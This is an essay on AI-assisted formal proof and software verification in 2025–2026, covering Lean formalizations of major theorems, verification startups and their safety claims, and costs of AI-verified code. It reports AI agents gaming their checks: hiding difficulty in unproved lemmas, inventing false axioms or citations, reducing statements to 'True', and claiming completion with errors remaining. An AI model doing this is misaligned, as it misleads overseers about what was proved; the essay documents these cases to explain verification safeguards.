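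Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that an AI might turn its own knowledge into verified code, which would require a kind of self-examination. The AI would have to understand what it had learned, but it would not have to show that its proof-checker was sound. Their rule is that "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." Dalrymple said in 2025 that he wanted AI systems to be able to extend ARIA's tools. This is compatible with the rule if the systems add only theorems and search methods, which the existing checker can still test. If they replaced the checker, someone would have to establish that the new one was sound.

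## 2025–2026: machine-written proofs in research mathematics

A year after AlphaProof's silver medal, general-purpose language models reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad without a proof assistant. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so people had to grade them. Grading a few contest answers is quick, but refereeing a research proof can take months. As language models began to work on open problems, Lean became a way to check which of their many proofs were correct.

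### Specialised provers and coding agents

Several groups built specialised provers in 2025, and *Lean Atlas* (2026) cites three with different methods. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used reinforcement learning to get better at splitting a goal into subgoals. Kimina-Prover was also trained with reinforcement learning, but to reason at length before writing a proof. Hilbert planned in ordinary language and kept breaking the formal proof into smaller pieces until it could prove each one.

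Aristotle, a commercial prover from the company Harmonic, often worked alongside general models. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aristotle formalized them. The problems were easy ones, according to Liu, and one had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese Olympiad selection test.

In another case, mathematicians used Aristotle to formalize a proof drafted by ChatGPT, and only afterwards noticed a gap in the draft. It relied on a function that was supposed to give different outputs for different inputs, but didn't. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports that when they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had substituted a function that worked. Lean had checked Aristotle's proof rather than ChatGPT's draft. A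 Lean file can therefore establish a theorem even if the accompanying paper contains a mistake.

Meanwhile, general coding agents had learned to write Lean. These are programs in which a language model edits files, runs commands and responds to the results. Galois found Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, surprisingly good at this, though it still needed a human "project manager". Research mathematics suits such agents because, besides choosing tactics, it involves writing definitions, inventing intermediate lemmas and organising many files, which is similar to ordinary programming. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that its team of agents formalized seven theorems from two research papers, while Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours.

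### Nine Erdős problems

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., May 2026) reported the first large-scale test of this approach on open problems. The system it describes, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, combines Lean with a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the basic version, the model receives a Lean file with a `sorry` in place of the proof. It edits the file, Lean reports any errors, and the model edits the file again in response. If a `sorry` remains at the end of a session, the model adds notes on its findings, and another session starts from there. The full version can also call AlphaProof to prove individual goals. Its copies share partial proofs, which a cheaper model ranks by how promising they look.

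The researchers ran the full version on 353 Erdős problems that already had Lean statements. It solved nine, including two from 1970, though some of the nine were variants of the original questions. One of them, Problem 125, concerns the sums formed by adding a number that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) to a number that uses only those digits in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question was whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive fraction of the whole numbers up to N for every large N. AlphaProof Nexus proved that they don't, since the fraction gets as close to zero as you like for some arbitrarily large values of N.

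Lean checked the proofs, and experts on the team checked that each solved statement matched the original conjecture. The second check was necessary because AlphaProof Nexus first proved a version of Problem 125 with a different meaning of "density", and had to solve the problem again after the researchers corrected the statement.

Lean was also useful when the system failed. In many unsuccessful attempts, the model moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words. In others, it presented an unproved lemma as a known result, but the researchers found that it had made the result up. A referee might miss either problem in an ordinary paper, but in Lean the unproved lemma is still marked with `sorry`.

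The researchers later tried the basic version on the nine solved problems, and it solved all of them. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the problems, but about twice as expensive on most of the others they compared. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic version with smaller models solved any. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute the basic version's success to stronger general models and feedback from Lean, and expect the full version's advantage to shrink. They compared the versions only on problems that the full version had already solved, so the basic one might also have solved some that the full one missed.

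AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, or 9 percent. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that general models later resolved between 22 and 30 percent of the same set, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. The newer figures include disproofs, so the comparison is not exact, but this kind of work clearly no longer required a specialised prover.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

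According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, so the mathematics was already known when Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof around the start of September 2026. Formalizing it was hard because published proofs skip many steps and rely on decades of earlier work, most of which nobody had formalized. Kevin Buzzard's formalization project at Imperial College London is funded from 2024 to 2029 and aims in that time only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s.

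A team of Claude agents finished in 11 days, according to Anthropic. They used a general-purpose model, which generated about six billion tokens (fragments of text). Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, helped build. The platform keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which, so an agent can prove one theorem while others prove the results it relies on. People wrote the one-line statement of the final theorem and sometimes suggested priorities, and the agents produced about 13 million lines of Lean.

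The agents also reviewed each other's statements. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how, on the last day, one agent approved a false lemma and another found a counterexample. Mistakes like this waste time, but they don't undermine the final theorem, because every lemma it uses needs a proof that Lean accepts.

Prove2Me checks each theorem separately and assumes the theorems it depends on. Anthropic's team therefore rebuilt all 29,511 theorems as a single project, which would have failed if any `sorry` or extra axiom remained. Comparator confirmed that the final statement was the intended one and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. The independent checker nanoda, slightly modified for speed, also accepted everything. Second checkers are valuable because Lean has had bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed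 that one such bug made a bogus proof of this same theorem look valid.

People have reviewed much less of the proof than Lean's kernel has, and according to the project's documentation, nobody has refereed it as mathematics. This hardly matters for Fermat's Last Theorem itself, because the statement is short and familiar. It matters more for the famous theorems the proof uses, such as Ribet's level-lowering theorem, because the agents proved only the special cases they needed. Citing the Lean version of Ribet's theorem as a proof of the general theorem would be wrong, even though the kernel accepted every step.

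The proof also takes a lot of work to maintain. Moving it to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib changed 26 percent of the proof files, and 19 percent needed individual repair. The seL4 team had similar trouble when its code changed, but here agents could do much of the repair.

### Navier–Stokes and OpenAI's catalogue

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof, produced by its agents, that a smooth solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can "blow up" when an external force acts on the fluid. In a blow-up, some quantity such as the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The agents also produced about 230,000 lines of Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post published the next day, called the result a solution to one of the Millennium Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute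 offers $1 million each. Liu points out that the result does not answer the open question of whether blow-up can happen without the force.

In November, Liu reported that even after Lean accepted the proof, there were disputes about who deserved credit and whether the formal statement captured the intended one. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described progress he and Levent Alpöge had made on related problems. Both groups used Lean partly as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing a readable paper, though a proof checker cannot show who had an idea first.

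In August, OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean proof. Its next release, in October, relied less consistently on Lean. After giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. According to Liu, about half were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, put the count at 719 by 9 October.

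Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warns in its notes that others do not and could contain errors. Even the Lean proofs may not have been reviewed by a human. One of the most striking claims is that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The catalogue includes a formalization of this result, but Kang and Kim found its review status listed as "unchecked".

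Outside review has been patchy. Liu's group ran its own error-finding program, OSVerify, on 11 of OpenAI's preprints and found mistakes in every one. The theorems may still be true, since authors can often repair a mistake, as Aristotle did. But the mistakes are a bad sign for the manuscripts that rely on ordinary-language proofs alone.

### An independently checked proof

On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood family, have real part exactly 1/2. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. It came from outside the catalogue and received the most thorough independent check of the autumn.

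The following day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explained why volunteers were confident in the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers then accepted the exported proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also published a record of his successful check, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

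This is a very strong example of outside checking, in which people checked a short statement and programs checked the rest. No person could read the whole proof, and even Alpöge said he released it before mastering the mathematics around it, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* reports. The Clay Institute applies a different standard, requiring publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a prize, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

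The proof also establishes OpenAI's claim that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, because it shows that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. But it does not show that OpenAI's argument was correct. On the same day, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations without an external force. Liu notes that no one had independently checked this proof yet and that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not released its numerical part.

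### What a proof costs

Simple proofs had become extremely cheap to produce. In *VERITAS*, Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested a system that prompts a general model for five proofs of each of the 244 theorems in the miniF2F test set. If Lean rejects all five, the system keeps the steps that worked and prompts the model to continue from there.

One of the problems is to prove that if a number greater than 10 is both a square and a cube, it is at least 64. If the number were smaller, its square root would be less than 8 and its cube root less than 4, which leaves only a few cases to check. All five attempts failed to prove the bound on the cube root. The system kept the steps before that bound, and the model then proved the bound another way.

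VERITAS proved 212 theorems for $1.44 with Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model, and 202 for $2.25 with GPT-6 Luna. These costs work out to about a cent or less per proved theorem and include failed attempts, but not the computer time for running Lean.

| Work | Starting point | Result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | 244 contest problems, stated in Lean | 212 or 202 proved | $1.44 or $2.25 in total |
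| General models in *OEIS Open* | 492 open conjectures | 22 to 30% resolved | at most $50 per conjecture |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 Erdős problems, stated in Lean | 9 solved | a few hundred dollars per solved problem |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | a known proof and a one-line statement | complete | about 6 billion output tokens |

The price of a contest proof is a poor guide to the price of a research proof. Contest problems need few concepts that Mathlib lacks, and with Haiku, five attempts were enough for 175 of the 244. The problems have also been public for years, so the training data may have included solutions. For the Fermat proof, the agents had to build large areas of mathematics that Mathlib lacked. They used a more capable model and about 200,000 output tokens per theorem in the final proof, roughly 16 times as many as VERITAS used with Haiku per theorem proved.

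Failed searches may account for most of the cost of work on open problems. The few hundred dollars per Erdős problem excludes the searches on the 344 problems that AlphaProof Nexus failed to solve. If every search had cost $300, the whole run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved problem. The real figure could be higher, because each failed search ran to its limit of 3,000 sessions. These prices also exclude the work of the people who wrote the Lean statements and the experts who checked them.

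## 2025–2026: companies selling verified reasoning and their safety arguments

Cheaper proofs attracted investors as well as mathematicians. Harmonic, the company behind Aristotle, raised $120 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion in November 2025 (Harmonic, *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence*). It had no revenue at the time (Reuters, *Robinhood CEO’s math-focused AI startup Harmonic valued at $1.45 billion*). Two months later, Harmonic was still offering Aristotle as a free trial and had not announced how it would charge for it (Axios, *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic*, 2026).

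Quinn Dougherty says in *How to solve secure program synthesis* that the maths companies' plan for making money involves some hand-waving. In the early 2026 issue of his newsletter, *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*, he jokes that this was the year investors pressed all of these companies to move into software.

### What the companies sell

In October 2026, Harmonic extended Aristotle to C programs and Verilog chip designs, CNA reported. Axiom Math, which has about 20 employees, has also moved from mathematics to code. Its prover got a perfect score on the Putnam contest in December 2025, and its founder, Carina Hong, now calls code verification "probably the next frontier", according to a New York Times story also published in The Indian Express as *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026).

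Other companies began with software. Logical Intelligence offers Aleph, an agent that converts code into proofs, and Noa, which looks for bugs in existing code. Upstarts Media's *Math-Whiz Startups Push A New Way* reports that Logical Intelligence's 16 staff include a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. &Truth launched in October 2026. Its co-founder Ilya Sergey (2026) wants to specify all the world's software and prove it correct and secure.

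| Company | Product | Reported funding | Investors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | proofs in mathematics, software and chip design | $120 million (November 2025), $295 million in total | Ribbit Capital, Sequoia, Nvidia |
| Axiom Math | proofs in mathematics, moving into software | $200 million (March 2026), at a valuation of $1.6 billion | Menlo Ventures, Greycroft, Madrona |
| &Truth | software verification | $70 million (October 2026) | |
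| Pramaana Labs | proved answers in tax, medicine and other regulated fields | $27 million (June 2026) | Khosla Ventures, Accel |
| Lanyon AI | scientific software generated together with its proofs | $10.6 million (August 2026) | Dimension |
| Midas | checks on the output of other AI systems | $10 million (February 2026) | Nova Global |
| Theorem | verification of AI-written software | $6 million | Khosla Ventures, Y Combinator |

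Most of these figures come from the companies, directly or through news reports. The figure for &Truth comes from Inc. Russia. Midas's first announcement named Valor Equity Partners as a co-leader of its funding round, but the corrected version, *World’s Leading Mathematicians Unveil Platform to Transform AI from Plausible to Provable* (2026), omits the firm.

Math Inc. is working with Galois on HighVoltage, a project that aims to show that AI can help verify the software behind critical infrastructure. A centre at RAND, an American research organisation, conceived and funds the project, according to Galois' *High Voltage*.

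The companies present their products partly as ways to make AI safer. They make four claims:

- Checking an AI's output removes false answers.
- Proved software can withstand hackers who use AI.
- Proof lets people oversee work they cannot follow.
- Training on formal proofs makes a model more reliable in general.

### Removing false answers

Pramaana Labs is turning the US tax code, clinical protocols and financial regulations into formal rules. When a customer asks a question, its system translates the question into a formal statement and tries to prove an answer from the rules. It then returns either a proof or the rule the answer would break. Pramaana Labs (2026) announced that the system "has never produced a confidently wrong verified answer."

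The same would be true of a system that refused every question, so a buyer also needs to know how often this one answers. SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026) repeats the claim without giving test results. Pramaana offers two precedents. AlphaProof shows that AI can find formal proofs, and a French project called Catala has turned parts of the country's tax and benefit rules into code. Neither tests whether a language model can translate a customer's question correctly.

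Suppose a tax rule lets people deduct the cost of a home office if they use the room only for work. A customer explains that she works in her spare room, where her mother sleeps at Christmas. If the model translates this as "the room is used only for work", the system can correctly prove that she qualifies for the deduction, even though she doesn't. The same thing happens if whoever encoded the rule left out the word "only". The proof rules out mistakes in reasoning from the formal facts and rules to the conclusion, which is valuable in a long tax calculation, but it does not check the facts or rules themselves.

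Harmonic claims that Aristotle eliminates hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. This claim is more convincing for contest mathematics, where the question is short and precise and people can check its formal version. Midas promises to prove outputs before they reach real-world systems in fields such as biotechnology and defence, where it is often unclear what formal statement to prove.

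Lanyon AI (2026) criticises its rivals for using a language model to write proofs about existing code, because the proof and the code might not match. In its own system, the model writes a short specification, and conventional software expands this into code and a proof together. If that software works, the code will always match the specification. However, a language model still writes the specification, so the system can produce provably correct code for the wrong task.

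### Withstanding AI hackers

AI has made it much cheaper to find and exploit software flaws. Jason Gross, who co-founded Theorem, argues that defenders therefore need protection that does not cost more each time attackers improve. In VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship*, he calls verification the only lasting way to get it. A better hacker may find a case that testers missed, but if a proof shows that no input can make a program write outside its own memory, no hacker can find one that does.

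The argument is sound for the properties that the proof covers. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* makes a broader but cautious claim that if AI can automate verification, then verification can scale, and security may depend less on racing to patch each new flaw. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded &Truth, told Cade Metz of the New York Times that the recent proofs of open conjectures are a reason to think this is now possible. But Metz notes that training AI to verify code is much harder than training it to prove theorems, because software is messier than mathematics.

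For *Who watches the watchers*, the blogger kirancodes had a Claude agent attack the Lean version of the zlib compression library for a weekend. The agent ran the library more than 105 million times on inputs meant to break it and found no memory vulnerabilities in the verified code. But the theorem does not cover the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. Anthropic and Theorem have since proved safety properties for parts of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic warns, according to РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof.

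A dispute about cryptographic software shows that code labelled "verified" can still contain faults. In early 2026 Symbolic Software (2026) published a series of faults in libraries from the company Cryspen, including three in code that Cryspen's documentation described as verified. One formal specification computed a different function from the official standard it was meant to describe. Nobody noticed that the code disagreed with this specification, because the developers had told the proof tool to accept the relevant part without checking it, much as `sorry` does in Lean.

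In another library, Symbolic Software found that some axioms describing processor instructions were false, which undermines any proof that relies on them. Cryspen fixed two other faults in that library in March. Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute, and Cryspen published a response, but buyers should look for these kinds of fault in any verified product.

Attackers can also get around correct code. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) lists four breaches from about one week. Attackers entered Vercel through an outside AI tool with too much access, and Bitwarden released a backdoor from a compromised component. At Lovable, any user could read any other user's project. KelpDAO lost $292 million after attackers compromised its single outside verifier, which then signed a forged message. Runtime Verification, which sells verification, says that the code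 in each case worked as written.

Proof could have helped with at least one of these. The Lovable code would have failed a reasonable specification, "Users can read only the projects they have permission to read." But a proof about KelpDAO's own code would probably have assumed that the outside verifier was honest.

According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, makes the related objection that a proof cannot protect a program from failing hardware or from its users' mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more faults in the verified code. Wilson has a commercial reason to say this, since Antithesis (2026) sells an alternative and had raised $105 million for it. But a test runs the real program, so it can expose a false assumption that every proof about the program shares.

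In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and finds serious difficulties in every gap between them. A proof about a program closes the gap between specification and implementation. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* points out that attackers can still exploit differences between the specification and the world. They can also use side channels, which leak information in ways the specification ignores, such as how long a calculation takes. Verification still leaves attackers with fewer ways in. According to Inc. Russia, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, thinks verification won't solve every problem but is an important line of defence.

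### Overseeing work that nobody reads

When VentureBeat asked Gross whether AI was already writing code faster than people could review it, he said he would not know how to review 60,000 lines. He thinks that unless oversight takes much less work, people will end up deploying systems they do not control. Theorem's approach is to have people review a short specification and machines check that the long program matches it.

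One of Theorem's customers had a 1,500-page specification and an old program that kept crashing, and wanted a replacement 100 times faster. Theorem condensed the 1,500 pages into an executable specification of a few hundred lines. Its system produced a 16,000-line program, which Theorem checked against the executable specification. The customer put the program into use without anyone reading its code. If the executable specification had 300 lines, a reviewer who read it instead of the code would read about one-fiftieth as many lines.

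This is a good example of outside checking, but the evidence comes from the company. The report does not say who confirmed that a few hundred lines captured everything important in the 1,500 pages. It also describes an "equivalence-checking harness", which does not necessarily mean a complete proof. Theorem spends more effort on verifying the more important parts of a program, so some behaviour may get weaker checks.

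According to CNA, the American fusion laboratory DIII-D said that Aristotle recreated some of its reactor's control software within four hours, using only one paper and a 254-word prompt. A prompt that short cannot include everything that matters about controlling a reactor. If Aristotle also wrote the formal specification, someone who understands the reactor would have to read it before the proof could count as oversight.

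June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run a company called Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security, Inc. Russia reports. A program with a proof of the wrong statement may get less scrutiny than it needs because the proof makes it look checked. Someone who wanted to avoid reading the program may also be reluctant to study its specification.

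Pramaana Labs goes further and wants proof to replace the human reviewer. Its chief executive, Ranjan Rajagopalan, says the person checking an AI's work will no longer serve as a "liability shield" once the AI can prove its answers. But a doctor or accountant who signs a document also takes responsibility for the facts in it, which a proof does not do. Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in the Indian Express story that it is not always possible to specify what correct code would be.

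### Making models more reliable in general

In *Can We Trust AI?*, an interview with Madrona, one of Axiom's investors, Hong argues that ordinary models learn to match human preferences, while some subjects, such as mathematics, need objective truth. A model that learns from a proof checker can't earn a reward by sounding persuasive, but this doesn't show that the training would make it more careful on other tasks.

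The best evidence from these companies is much narrower. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* describes a test on VERINA, a benchmark in which an AI must prove that programs meet their specifications. Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 statements and disproved 23, leaving six unresolved. One disproof concerned a program that picks the most frequent numbers in a list. Given `[4, 1, 2, 1, 4]` and asked for two numbers, the program should return 4 and 1, which both appear twice. The specification also required a particular order for ties, which the program did not follow. The disproof ran compiled code, so it depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

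Harmonic's result shows that skill at proving theorems in mathematics transferred to proving theorems about small programs, which AI researchers call transfer learning. Axiom reports high scores on a similar test. But in Harmonic's test both tasks involve writing Lean, and the same checker catches the mistakes. We can't tell from either company's result whether its model makes fewer errors when it summarises a medical record or advises a customer, where no checker rejects bad answers. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model, include formal proofs in the training data of only one, and compare their mistakes on ordinary questions.

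A checker also rewards any valid proof, even if its author reasoned badly. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that formal code can be sloppy, and that this is a serious problem for anyone hoping to build superintelligence by using formal proof to reinforce good reasoning.

### Faster progress for everyone

If training against a checker does make AI better at programming, the companies may speed up the development of the systems they hope to make safe, because AI that programs better can help build the next AI. The same tools can also help attackers. A failed attempt to prove a program safe may reveal an input that breaks it, and a hacker could run the same search on software whose owners have not checked it this way.

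The late 2025 issue of *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025) discusses Logical Intelligence's bet that AI should search over the structure of programs rather than write them as ordinary text. Dougherty had ideas for improving this approach but declined to publish them because he was not convinced that defenders would gain more than everyone else, and he didn't think society was ready.

The usual reply is that defenders need these tools more than attackers do. People will use AI to write and attack software anyway, and cheap verification lets defenders remove whole classes of flaw. Ammann's writing on AI resilience depends on defenders doing this. The small companies also probably make little difference to the overall pace, since general models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already produced many of the year's most impressive proofs. This is a fair defence of the companies,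 but it does not address the worry about the training method, which the large developers can use too.

Whether defenders gain more also depends on what people choose to verify. Dougherty advises newsletter readers to assume that, by default, progress in formal methods won't improve AI security. Companies will verify what customers pay for, which so far includes tax advice, chip designs and cryptocurrency software. Dougherty is interested in using verified software to confine an AI, as people might do with seL4, but someone has to decide to pay for that. HighVoltage exists because RAND chose to fund work on critical infrastructure.

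## 2025–2026: the price of verifying software, and the competitiveness objection again

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. At the time, even engineers who wrote software for aircraft and medical devices rarely used formal verification, because the proofs took so much work. Over the following year, several groups verified software with AI and reported how long it took and, in some cases, what it cost.

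### Short programs

VeriContest, a benchmark published in May 2026, contains 1,007 programming-contest problems in Rust. Each comes with an expert-reviewed specification and a program that passes the contest's tests. One of the benchmark's four tasks is to prove that the program meets the specification. GPT-5.5, the best of the ten models tested, did this for 14 percent of the problems on its first attempt.

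In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs for all 1,007 problems. The team built its own verifier, which translates the program and specification into Lean. An agent then writes the proof, with up to three hours and 40 official checks per theorem. The result is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier 14 percent. But the team also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, using the benchmark's original format, and it failed on only one, so newer models probably account for much of the improvement.

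One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a number. The program stores the digits it still has to process and the digits it has already reversed, and moves one digit across at each step:

```
(123, 0) → (12, 3) → (1, 32) → (0, 321)
```

A proof that covers every possible input needs an invariant. Opus 5.5 found one without help, which is that finishing the reversal from any of these states gives the right answer. This is true at the start and each step preserves it, so when no digits remain, the second number must be the answer. The model wrote the whole proof, about 150 lines of Lean, in about two minutes. Most of the labour on seL4 also went into invariants, though much more complicated ones.

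The main run took 35 hours and cost $1,792 for 1,325 theorems, or $1.35 each. In a second run, a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, tried every theorem first, and Opus 5.5 proved the 179 that Luna could not. The recorded cost fell to $643, or $0.48 per theorem, though the true cost is somewhat higher because some sessions left no usage record. Neither figure includes the cost of writing the original specifications or programs.

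*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT thesis supervised by Tegmark, tested models on writing both the program and its proof. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95 percent of 423 Lean specifications, but Yao described verified code as still too expensive for most production use.

### A cryptographic library

The messaging app Signal uses a Rust library called curve25519-dalek for some of its cryptography. Three people had verified the library in what they describe as a focused five-month effort. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) had an AI system called CryptoProver verify it again without access to the existing proof. This took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in API fees.

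CryptoProver started from human-written contracts, which specify what each public function must do, and a collection of trusted facts about arithmetic. A Claude model wrote all the intermediate specifications and proofs. Verus, a verifier for Rust that relies on the solver Z3, checked them.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the 11.4 hours and the five months are not directly comparable. The five months are calendar time rather than hours worked. People had also divided the library into parts and decided what order to prove them in before CryptoProver started. The researchers had tuned the system on the same library, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

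An earlier version of CryptoProver ran for 52 hours, cost $1,452 and reported that it had proved 97.1 percent of the library. A manual audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, ten of them false. Each axiom made a claim about an output without connecting it to the inputs, much like an axiom that c = a + b for *any* three numbers. The prompt had told the agent not to add axioms. Sun and colleagues then replaced such instructions with eight automatic checks, including ones that reject new axioms, changes to the fixed specifications and attempts to look up the old proof. Without CryptoProver's checks and tools, the same model spent $1,117 and reported that it had finished, although seven errors remained.

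CryptoProver also verified a smaller library, chacha20, in 15 minutes for $4.14, after people had written and validated a formal version of the official standard. For both libraries, the proofs establish that the code computes the right results, but not that the cryptography is secure or that an attacker cannot learn secrets by timing the calculations. One of the researchers is Clark Barrett of &Truth, which has a commercial interest in such results.

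### Signal's compiled code

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof about libsignal, the library that implements Signal's encryption protocol. The protocol keeps changing its keys so that someone who steals one cannot read earlier messages and the conversation can become private again once the thief loses access. DeepMind's system, AlphaProof Code, proved properties like these for the compiled program, the instructions that an Arm processor runs. A compiler fault therefore could not undermine this proof, whereas it could have undermined the original proof of seL4.

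The work took four weeks. Agents wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million to connect it to the processor's instructions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Human experts reviewed every specification and the 1 percent of the codebase that the agents flagged. To test the system, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into the code. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the system proved each faulty version insecure.

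Libnanews' *Signal* puts the specifications and processor description, which people have to trust, at about 26,000 lines. This is a tiny fraction of the proof's length, but about three times the length of seL4's C code. The proof also assumes that the low-level cryptography works. Sun and colleagues verified a low-level cryptographic library, but their Verus proof covers Rust source code, so it does not automatically justify that assumption in a Lean proof about compiled code.

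DeepMind contrasts its four weeks with the years that, by its own estimate, expert teams have historically needed. The four weeks are calendar time, and the researchers had a head start because Signal had already verified smaller parts of the code. Google would not disclose the cost, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026).

### Moving CompCert to Lean

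The proof of CompCert, the verified C compiler, was written for Rocq, and Lean cannot use it directly. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed a team of AI agents to rebuild the compiler and its proof in Lean in about six weeks, turning 149,000 lines of Rocq into 392,000 lines of Lean.

The first version of CompCert took three person-years and was less than a third as long, but the comparison is unfair to Leroy, who had to design the compiler and discover why it was correct, while the agents had his definitions, theorems and proofs to work from. They still had to adapt much of this. For instance, CompCert describes the behaviour of a program that never stops as an endless list of events, a kind of object Lean does not directly support. The agents replaced the list with a function that returns the event at any given position, then proved that the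 arguments about such programs still worked.

The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements first and left most of the 4,908 required proofs for later. The first audit found that they had reduced 1,091 of the statements to `True`. Lean had accepted these because `True` is a valid theorem, which can be proved in one word. Agents also reviewed and repaired the statements in repeated rounds, which used about 59 percent of the project's recorded tokens, more than all the other work combined, including the proofs.

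Of the expert's 1,071 messages, nearly 90 percent were about workflow and coordination, and only three gave technical direction. When the expert stopped the automatic proving stage, 471 proofs were unfinished. Agents finished them in sessions where the expert chose the files but did not suggest how to prove anything.

The project used 83.5 billion tokens, or about 17 million per required proof. Most of these tokens were text that the models had already processed, which is billed at a discount when reused. At an average price of $1 per million tokens, the bill would be $83,500.

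### Comparing the cases

Slides from Lean in June 2026 give another comparison, for verifying the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for blockchains. The borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. The verification came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days with AI, against an estimated five to six months without it. At 22 working days a month, that is four to five times faster than the estimate.

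| Work | Time with AI | Reported machine cost | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriContest, 1,325 theorems | 35 hours (main run) | $1,792, or $643 in the cheaper run | earlier AI: 14% of problems at the first attempt |
| curve25519-dalek | 11.4 hours, after human preparation | $467 | five months for three people, as they reported it |
| Signal's compiled library | four weeks | undisclosed | "years", DeepMind's own estimate |
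| Move borrow checker | 27 working days | | five to six months, an estimate |
| CompCert in Lean | about six weeks for one expert | 83.5 billion tokens | three person-years for the original, smaller version |

None of these comparisons includes recorded human hours for work both with and without AI. The Move figures come closest, but one side of that comparison is a guess about work that nobody did.

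### Pricing seL4 by the goal

Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, estimated what it would cost to prove seL4 with AI. The existing proof involves about 70,000 separate goals, and the project's records contain about 140,000 if we include earlier versions. Xu and colleagues multiplied these numbers by $12.60, the average cost per problem of another group's agent, AxProverBase, on several benchmarks:

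```
 70,000 × $12.60 ≈ $0.9 million
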